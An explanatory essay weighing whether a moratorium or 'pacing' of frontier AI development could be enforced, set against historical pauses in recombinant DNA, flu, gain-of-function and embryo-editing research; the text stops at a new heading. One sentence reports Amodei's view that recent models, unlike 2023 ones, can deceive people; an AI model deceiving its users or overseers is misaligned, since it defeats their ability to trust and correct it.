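# Can a Moratorium on AI Research Be Made Practical?

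## What would an AI moratorium stop, and who has called for one?

An AI moratorium, or pause, is an agreed or ordered stop to a defined kind of artificial intelligence work, for a set time or until some condition is met. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter to AI laboratories from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The people asking for a moratorium have since come to include senior scientists at the companies that build the most capable systems and a coalition of civil-society groups. Their demands differ, and some people who want AI to slow down firmly oppose stopping it.

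Whether a moratorium could work depends heavily on what it would have to stop, and is a separate question from whether the danger justifies one. A government can look for very large data centres if it wants to prevent the building of very large models, but to prevent a line of research it would have to look for something much smaller, possibly a few people and some code.

### How developers build and run a frontier model

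A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Like other modern models, it consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by repeatedly passing text, images and practice tasks through it and adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve its output. They can then run the model, which means using it for questions and tasks without changing the weights, so a halt to training would not stop them from running existing models.

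Training and running both need compute, the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI. Two units recur in proposals to limit it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is the total number used. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip made for data centres, and it lets analysts add up chips of different makes. The two units are linked by simple multiplication:

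size of run = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

An H100 chip can carry out roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of these chips, working at 40 per cent of that peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). One thousand would take about two and a half years to reach the same total. A limit on the total computation in a training run would therefore apply to both the larger and the smaller developer, while a limit on the number of chips in one place may not affect the smaller one.

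Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute, complicates any compute limit. If researchers halve the compute a given capability needs, a developer held to 3 × 10^25 FLOP can build what used to take 6 × 10^25. A fixed cap therefore loosens over time unless regulators keep lowering it or research on methods slows as well. Open-weight models raise a different difficulty because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

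Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, has moved to the centre of the debate in 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. He is partly describing what he sees at work. If he is right, training models and running them are becoming harder to separate, because a company that obeyed a ban on new training runs could still use its existing models to develop better methods, and start from a stronger position when the ban ended.

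### What a moratorium could forbid

In its 2023 letter, the institute asked laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Other work could continue, and the institute said it did not want "a pause on AI development in general". The letter gave no measure of "more powerful", and nobody knows exactly how capable a model is until someone has trained it. Anyone enforcing the rule would therefore have needed a proxy they could check before training, most obviously training compute, measured in FLOP. Setting the limit at the level of the best existing model would also have let every laboratory behind OpenAI spend the six months catching up.

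Limits on chips and data centres would act earlier, by restricting the computing power available to train models. The institute's letter quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Under that rule companies could go on training, researching and selling, but their models could not grow as quickly. Stricter versions would stop new data centres or cut off funding for them.

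A ban on release is the easiest of these rules to police from outside, because a company can hardly hide that it is selling a model to the public. But the company could still build a stronger model and use it internally, including for AI research. That is presumably why the civil-society coalition of September 2026 asked for more. In the joint statement printed in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), the coalition asked companies to stop development, deployment and sale, and investors to pause their financing.

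Research is the hardest thing to write a rule about. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, asked every country for "a halt to the development of the most dangerous capabilities" in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), and singled out recursive self-improvement. Four days later, the institute's policy director wanted countries to press companies only to "limit the use of" recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). An engineer who asks a model to fix the code for a training run is already, in a small way, using AI to build AI. Neither statement gave the definition a halt would need to settle whether this engineer is breaking the law, or the quantity a limit would need.

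### Pause, pacing and conditional ban

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would have time to confirm that they had. A conditional ban forbids something that does not yet exist until certain conditions hold. The leading example is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, whose signers want nobody to develop AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

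A breach is easier to identify under some of these forms than others. Under a pause, a single training run over the limit is a clear breach. Under pacing, a breach is a matter of degree, so a company accused of going too fast will be able to dispute the accusation. A ban on superintelligence requires someone to judge how close a project is to creating it before it exists.

The four best-known calls since 2023 cover all three forms. The fourth column gives signature counts, which kept growing after each launch.

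| Call | What the signers asked for | When it would end | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023, Future of Life Institute | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After six months or more | Over 1,100 in the first days; later 31,810 |
| October 2025, Future of Life Institute | No development of superintelligence | On broad scientific consensus about safety and strong public buy-in | 71,390 on one count; later 134,015 |
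| July 2026, company staff | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing | Not applicable: no stop requested | 1,134 at launch; later 1,386 |
| September 2026, civil-society coalition | No development, deployment, financing or sale of frontier AI | When five conditions hold | More than 60 organisations and experts |

### The people behind the calls

The first signatories of the March 2023 letter included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who drew most of the attention, as well as Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI helped create a popular image generator, and Connor Leahy, who ran another AI laboratory (Kahn, 2023). The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to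 write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The institute cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as proof that society can stop a technology.

The superintelligence statement drew a much odder coalition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Hinton and the right-wing media figure Steve Bannon among the signers. The institute's own release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also names Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and five Nobel laureates. One signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said he was not asking for a moratorium "in the usual sense", but for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human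 extinction.

The statement drew broad support partly because it is short, and its wording leaves a good deal open. The release defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's page says "essentially all". A model could easily meet the first definition without meeting the second. There is also no one responsible for declaring that scientists agree or that the public has bought in. The institute published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This is some evidence of public support for the ban, though the institute both commissioned the poll and campaigned for the ban.

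The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) matter because they are the people who would have to slow AI development. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the text, and stressed that the signers were not asking anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

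The staff acknowledged that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. In personal comments published alongside the text, Sutskever added that the measures work only if they are international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped laboratories would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government got involved. These people have a stake in the outcome, and a company under pressure to slow down may find it convenient to say that it can't do so alone. Still, they know the work, and they were asking for tools that would constrain them.

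By late September the subject had reached the United Nations General Assembly. Aguirre recounted that Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Twenty-two leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and South Africa, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access, and perhaps an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. They did not ask for a pause, and neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed.

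The civil-society groups thought this approach too weak. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the coalition's size. The coalition's statement of 29 September, reproduced by Media Rights Agenda, makes the broadest demand of the four. The signatories had seen companies resume accelerated development after each warning, and concluded that "voluntary commitments are not enough". Their moratorium would last until there is independent certification of advanced models, disclosure of safety spending and incidents, human rights and environmental duties backed by criminal liability, a ban on capabilities nobody can reliably control, and strict limits on AI in sectors such as health and finance.

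Most of those conditions are laws and institutions, whereas the superintelligence statement's condition depends on scientific opinion. This makes them easier to check but slow to meet, because the certification depends on international standards that governments would first have to negotiate. The ban's scope is also loose, because the coalition defines frontier AI by its potential consequences, as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm to humans. A regulator could not tell from a data centre's electricity use whether a model meets that definition, and a company could dispute whether any particular model does.

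### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

Among people who want AI to slow down, Amodei has made the most developed argument against a moratorium. As part of that argument, he wrote in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so he thought studying their alignment (whether an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend) was like doing psychology on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

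This is a fair point about laboratory work on alignment, but it is weaker against the rest of the 2023 letter. The institute also wanted time to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and create a system of audits, none of which had to wait for more capable models. Amodei now asks governments for several similar measures, such as outside testing and auditing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that the benefits of AI are great. He also believes that safe development is possible, and said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. These are mainly reasons why a halt would be unwise. The argument about authoritarian states could also be a reason why a halt would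 not hold, but only if those states would refuse to join or would cheat, which has to be judged from evidence about treaties and inspection.

Amodei wants a three-step plan that begins with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access inside AI companies. He also wants legislation that includes speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rightly treats that speed limit as separate from the general pacing of the frontier. Amodei and Aguirre both want a legal limit on AI that builds AI, so they are much closer on this one activity than the quarrel over the word "pause" suggests. They disagree about how much of it to allow and whether to halt anything else.

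Pacing has the same practical difficulties as a pause. Someone has to measure the pace, verify it and get rivals to agree to it. Inspectors who could not find a forbidden training run would probably also miss one that was merely too fast. The best reply on Amodei's side is probably that each participant gives up less under pacing than under a pause, so fewer will be tempted to cheat.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has less to fear than its rivals from a rule that slows everyone equally, so the rivals have a reason to distrust such a rule even if it is a good one.

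### Four tests of practicality

A proposal for a moratorium, or for pacing with any force behind it, has to pass four tests before anyone can call it practical.

1. **The rule can be stated.** A developer must be able to tell in advance whether a planned piece of work is legal, and an inspector must be able to reach the same answer. A FLOP limit does well here. "Dangerous capabilities" does badly.
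2. **Enough actors join.** The rule has to cover everyone who could reach the forbidden capability within its lifetime. In 2023 the institute called them "all key actors", and the number depends on how much compute the work needs and how fast algorithmic progress reduces it.
3. **Inspectors find breaches in time.** This is the job of verification, the checks that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping a rule. The hard case is a covert project, AI development hidden from the inspectors of an agreement. Finding it eventually is no use if it has already succeeded. What counts is the response window, the time a state has to act after a rival secretly resumes development and before the rival gains a decisive lead.
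4. **The response deters.** Somebody must be willing and able to impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating, and the would-be cheat has to believe it. For a company the penalty might be a fine or the loss of a market. For a state that expects a decisive lead, it would have to be a great deal more.

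## Why did earlier scientific pauses hold, and where did they fail?

Since 1974, biologists have several times agreed to stop some of their own work, and governments have several times stopped funding it. Short pauses on a few clearly described experiments have held, as far as anyone can tell. Longer restrictions have held mainly among researchers who depended on public money, and people who had private money or were determined enough to be first have sometimes got around them. This record supports a more limited claim than the one the Future of Life Institute drew from it in 2023.

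### The letter of July 1974

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. Talbot describes the basic method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut open plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosomes, and mixes them with DNA from another species. Some of the loops close around a foreign gene. The researcher then puts these loops back into bacteria, which copy the foreign gene every time they divide.

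The worry began when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, and one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg to talk him out of it. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz told him she would not continue, and the laboratory dropped the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had spliced genes into bacteria. Participants at a scientific meeting asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg.

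Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science* that July, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** giving bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, when that strain did not already have it, or combining resistances to useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature.
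- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

A biologist could tell quite easily whether a planned experiment belonged on this list, and much of the field's work did not. Many laboratories wanted to link ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, and the letter's eleven signatories asked only that nobody do so "lightly". They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile work might never happen as a result. To provide a way out of the pause, they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the following year to review the evidence.

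Boyer and Cohen both signed, so two of the people best placed to do the forbidden experiments had publicly promised not to. The pause lasted seven months. Cook-Deegan found no known violation in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* even calls the pause "universally observed", although many scientists had protested. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so the evidence is only that no breach became known, but trusting it would not be far-fetched.

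It is still fairly good evidence, because the field was small (the letter mentions "several groups" planning such work) and scientists gained little from experiments they could not publish.

### From a pause to containment rules

About 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most work should go ahead behind barriers matched to four levels of estimated risk. Minimal-risk work required lab coats and no eating at the bench. Low-risk work also required restricted access and safety cabinets, and moderate-risk work added gloves and negative air pressure to those requirements. High-risk work required air locks, showers on leaving and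 treatment of all waste.

The conference added biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids that survive poorly outside a laboratory. Researchers who used safer organisms could work in less elaborate laboratories, so those who wanted to get on with their experiments had a good reason to develop them. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits: those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, those using toxin genes, and those growing cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

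NIH's new advisory committee adopted these terms as interim rules within a day of the meeting. The full guidelines took another sixteen months, and NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar terms when it announced them on 23 June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and organisms from EK1 to EK3, and specified which combination each kind of permitted experiment required. An EK2 bacterium, for example, had to be so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

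NIH then loosened the rules as evidence came in. A workshop in June 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that added DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH lowered many requirements in December 1978 and added a procedure for further changes. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that NIH relaxed the rules in 1980 for the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies, then exempted work with it in July 1981. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed that year to make the whole system voluntary. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

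### Who could punish a breach

NIH's power came from its grants. It paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, and its guidelines bound its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies soon imposed the same rules on the researchers they funded. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment measures, which would have made work that broke the rules harder to publish.

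Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School said the dangers of recombinant DNA research were imaginary. When an environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments, NIH suspended his recombinant DNA funding for five months while it investigated. Cook-Deegan concludes that Thomas had followed the safety rules throughout and that the missing agreement was a bureaucratic problem. Other scientists had good reason to be careful if a paperwork problem could interrupt their funding for five months.

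They also feared what politicians might do. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the research proceed under slightly stricter NIH rules. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, with proposals ranging from laboratory licences to a total moratorium. Fredrickson in effect told scientists who disliked his committee to consider the alternative.

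None of the 16 bills reached the floor of either house. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons: scientists increasingly agreed that the risk was low, the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits, NIH brought outsiders onto its committee, and biologists lobbied hard. The threat of a law probably helped keep researchers compliant while it lasted, but no federal law ever bound the companies.

### An uncertified plasmid and a trip abroad

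In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin. In January the NIH committee provisionally approved a new and better plasmid, pBR322, but nobody was allowed to use it until the NIH director had certified it. UCSF heard about the approval by telephone, and Axel Ullrich, a researcher newly arrived from Germany, apparently thought this meant he could use the plasmid and began work.

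His laboratory learned on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified. Ullrich continued anyway and by early March had confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. On 19 March, after the head of his department had spoken to NIH's deputy director, he destroyed the bacteria. He repeated the work with a plasmid that NIH certified in April, and UCSF announced its success in May without mentioning the breach. The public learned of the breach only when *Science* reported it on 30 September.

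The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. Yi describes a suspicion that the published experiment was not performed as the paper said, because the team finished it only three weeks after NIH certified the second plasmid. UCSF and NIH both investigated and closed their investigations without further action. A federal judge later questioned whether those investigations were complete, in a patent case that was still under appeal when Cook-Deegan wrote.

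The breach harmed no one. NIH certified pBR322 in July, and it turned out to be safer than the alternatives. The episode is still poor evidence that self-policing works. The initial mistake was innocent, but the laboratory continued after learning of the mistake, and a journalist made the matter public. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

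Martin Cline's breach was deliberate. Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat an inherited blood disease by inserting genes into patients' cells. In July 1980, while his university's review board was still considering the plan, he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy, and misled both patients about what he was using. The board rejected his proposal the day after he finished. Rumours spread among blood specialists, and when an NIH ethicist confronted him, he denied it. A newspaper broke the story in October.

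Cline was still bound by the rules abroad because his funding and university were American. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to his applications. Cook-Deegan thinks the penalty was fitting for a man who had been seeking reputation. But it came after the experiment, and would have been little use if the treatment had endangered anyone beyond the two patients.

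### Companies outside the rules

Most companies said they would follow the NIH guidelines voluntarily. From 1980, NIH let them register experiments and have new organisms certified, and it protected their trade secrets. Stanford, which had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, said it would require industrial licensees to follow the guidelines too.

For *Biotechnology* (1987), the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed the committees that oversaw recombinant DNA research inside universities and companies. Only about half of the companies doing such research had registered a committee with NIH. Those that had registered generally followed the rules more closely than public institutions did. For example, 73 per cent had emergency plans, against 41 per cent in the public sector. The comparison probably makes industry look more careful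 than it was, since it excludes the companies that had not registered, and those that volunteered were presumably the more careful ones. Public institutions also had lapses, including one at Montana State University, where a researcher had recently released engineered organisms outdoors without asking either his committee or the Environmental Protection Agency.

Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, found a legal way around the guidelines. Cloning the natural human insulin gene would have required a P4 laboratory, so Boyer hired chemists to build the gene artificially. The guidelines did not cover this because they were aimed at unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA. This was a good outcome for safety, since the restriction led researchers to a method without the feared hazard. But if the aim had been to stop bacteria from making human hormones, the restriction would have failed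 within months. Genentech announced its first success, with the hormone somatostatin, in December 1977.

### Did Asilomar ask the right people?

Critics have long objected that the scientists at Asilomar regulated themselves and chose an easy question. Baltimore opened the meeting by setting aside military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not invite him. Berg later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", a remark that *Trust in Science* quotes in discussing Asilomar as a precedent for genome editing. Few participants knew about Stanford's patent application, but Berg did, and he worried that publicity about it would derail the talks on safety.

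Defenders reply that the meeting could answer the narrow question. Scientists could test whether a bacterium survives outside a laboratory, and they did, but arguments about human nature might have gone on indefinitely. NIH also opened up the process afterwards. By the end of 1978 its committee had grown from 14 scientists to 25 members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment. Cook-Deegan argues that rigid statutes would have been a serious mistake because the research became so useful and the hazards proved so small.

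The defenders are right about the practical result, although it was partly luck, because nobody knew in 1975 that the hazards would prove small. The critics' point also limits the precedent, since the experts agreed quickly by leaving out the people and subjects most likely to prevent agreement.

### Pauses on dangerous viruses

The influenza pause of 2012 followed the 1974 model closely. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. In January 2012, amid alarm over whether journals should publish the details, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to work that might make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals.

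The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers ended it for laboratories in countries that had settled their safety rules, and told laboratories in the United States, or with American funding, to wait for the US government's rules. No breach is known. The pause delayed new experiments but did not contain the results that had prompted it, because both of the disputed papers were published in 2012.

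The US government imposed the next halt, on some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It could only ask privately funded researchers to stop as well. NIH exempted some projects, and the pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

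The main dispute was over which research the pause covered. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that shared grant money with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether its planned work on bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. NIH accepted that it did not, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which mice became sicker with an altered virus. EcoHealth disputed this. In January 2025 the government barred the group from federal funding for five years. NIH had relied on the researchers to report any result that exceeded the limit, and the penalty took years.

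President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went further, ending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such funding in the United States until officials had written a new policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order asked officials to propose a strategy for research without federal money, because the government had no equivalent way to control it.

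From 1980, US federal rules required an ethics board to review any research on in vitro fertilisation before the government could fund it, but the government had let the board lapse. A supposedly temporary restriction became a ban on federal funding that lasted until 1993. Fertility research continued in private clinics, and Congress's technology advisers concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct way to influence that research.

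### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations inherit. Restrictions on it are older than the tools that made it practical. Cook-Deegan records that by 1997 Germany treated it as a crime, Britain's licensing authority could not permit it, and the American advisory committee would "not at present entertain" proposals for it. In 2015, after the cheap editing tool CRISPR arrived, scientists including Berg and Baltimore urged colleagues not to use it to make gene-edited babies.

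He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, implanted edited human embryos despite calls for a pause. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos but did not make it a specific crime until 2021.

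In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, called in *Nature* for a formal moratorium. Governments would promise not to allow births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each could set its own policy if it gave notice and publicly justified its decision. Governments never jointly committed to the moratorium.

Embryo editing has since attracted private investment. In 2025, at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced that they would research its use to prevent disease, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. US law stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it does not forbid privately funded laboratory work. In May 2025, three scientific and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year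 moratorium on clinical use, but the start-ups can do a lot of preparation without breaking it.

A ban's wording can also cover procedures its drafters never considered. Cook-Deegan describes a 1995 proposal to spare children an inherited disease of the mitochondria, cell structures with a few genes of their own, by moving the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's. The change would be heritable, and the procedure was very likely a crime in Germany. The American committee could have revised its one sentence after public notice, while Germany would have needed a new statute. Britain changed its law to allow such treatments in 2015.

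### Mirror life

The molecules of life have a handedness. Proteins, for example, use left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such an organism could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create one without compelling evidence of safety, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt.

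The researchers thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which work should be off limits, because mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine and harmless on their own. So far scientists have given up little by holding back, and nobody has been able to build the bacterium anyway, so the case is not yet strong evidence that a pause can hold. Its timing is more interesting, because the researchers acted before any company had a product to protect.

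### The conditions that recur

| Restriction | In force | Who could punish a breach | Known breaches | What ended it, or would |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two types of recombinant DNA experiment | July 1974 to February 1975 | No one formally | None | Containment rules |
| NIH recombinant DNA guidelines | From 1976, with steady loosening | NIH, through grants | UCSF in 1977; Cline in 1980; a few others | Evidence of low risk removed most limits |
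| More transmissible H5N1 | January 2012 to January 2013 | No one formally | None | New national safety rules |
| US funding for gain-of-function work on three kinds of virus | October 2014 to December 2017 | Federal funders | None established; one grant in dispute | Review before funding |
| US order on dangerous gain-of-function research | From May 2025 | Federal funders | None known | A replacement policy |
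| Births from edited embryos | No common start; national laws and guidelines | National courts and regulators | He Jiankui's three | No agreed end |
| Creation of mirror bacteria | From December 2024 | Funders, by refusing money | None | Compelling evidence of safety |

The two voluntary pauses with no known breach, in 1974 and 2012, each covered a few experiments that a specialist could recognise. Few laboratories could do the work, and the leading ones had signed. Researchers could carry on with most of their other projects, and they expected to resume the paused ones fairly soon. Because both pauses had all these features, it is hard to say which mattered most. The short duration was probably important. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have respected the DNA rules so well if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible.

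Over longer periods, pauses held largely because researchers depended on a single funder. Cline could leave the country, but he still needed NIH funding. The rules also stayed credible because NIH relaxed them when the evidence changed, so scientists who obeyed them did not have to give up a career's work over a danger that few colleagues still believed in. Where money came from elsewhere, as in fertility medicine, restrictions on public funding moved the research rather than stopping it.

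None of these pauses had to hold against a government determined to break it. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses Asilomar alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty negotiated by states that took effect a month later, on 26 March 1975. NIH's committee relied on that treaty in 1982, when it decided that its guidelines did not need a separate ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but was secretly running a very large biological weapons programme at the time, and the treaty provided no inspectors to look for it.

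## Is AI harder to pause than genetic engineering?

In 1974, biologists paused work that a well-equipped university laboratory could do. Many people think AI is harder to stop, because it needs only computers and spreads as software. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a reply to the 2023 pause letter, argues that the uranium and centrifuges needed for nuclear weapons are hard to get, while data and computing power are "readily accessible", so a breach of an AI moratorium would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, made a similar case in 2026 in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. He thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for writing AI rules but a poor one for enforcing them, because AI's ingredients are "all distributed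 across the global economy".

Genetic engineering is a better comparison for this argument than nuclear weapons because its materials were always easy to get, yet short pauses held. Existing AI is very hard to withdraw, but stopping the development of new AI is in some ways easier than stopping a biology experiment.

| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Gene editing today | Frontier AI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
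| Who does the work | A few university groups | Thousands of laboratories, some clinics and start-ups | A handful of companies |
| Who pays | Mainly one government agency | Governments, universities and investors | Companies and their investors |
| Cost of entry | A biology laboratory | A biology laboratory; for a birth, a fertility clinic too | Billions of dollars' worth of chips |
| Physical inputs | Enzymes, plasmids and bacteria | Enzymes and RNA available by mail order | Specialised chips and a city's worth of electricity |
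| Copying a result | Bacteria copy the gene as they divide | Easy for methods; each embryo needs a new edit | Nearly free once the weights are public |
| Money at stake | Little before 1976 | Tens of millions of dollars in embryo start-ups, far more in medicine | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| Visible sign of a breach | None outside the laboratory | A pregnancy or a birth | A very large data centre; little for research |

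### Few developers, a great deal of money

Frontier AI is closer to the small field of genetic engineering in 1974 than to today's gene editing in the number of people who would have to stop. CRISPR, which uses a strand of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA, has spread to thousands of laboratories, while very few companies carry out the largest AI training runs. Our World in Data, using a database from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the seven models with the highest compute estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest, and Anthropic clearly belongs among the leaders, but the full list of leading companies would still be short.

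These companies have far more to lose than the biologists did. In 1974 nobody was selling anything made by a spliced bacterium. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. At roughly $40,000 each, the price of its B300 model, they would bring in more than $200 billion. By comparison, Preventive has raised $30 million for embryo editing. AI also has no single funder with the power that NIH had.

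### The price of a frontier training run

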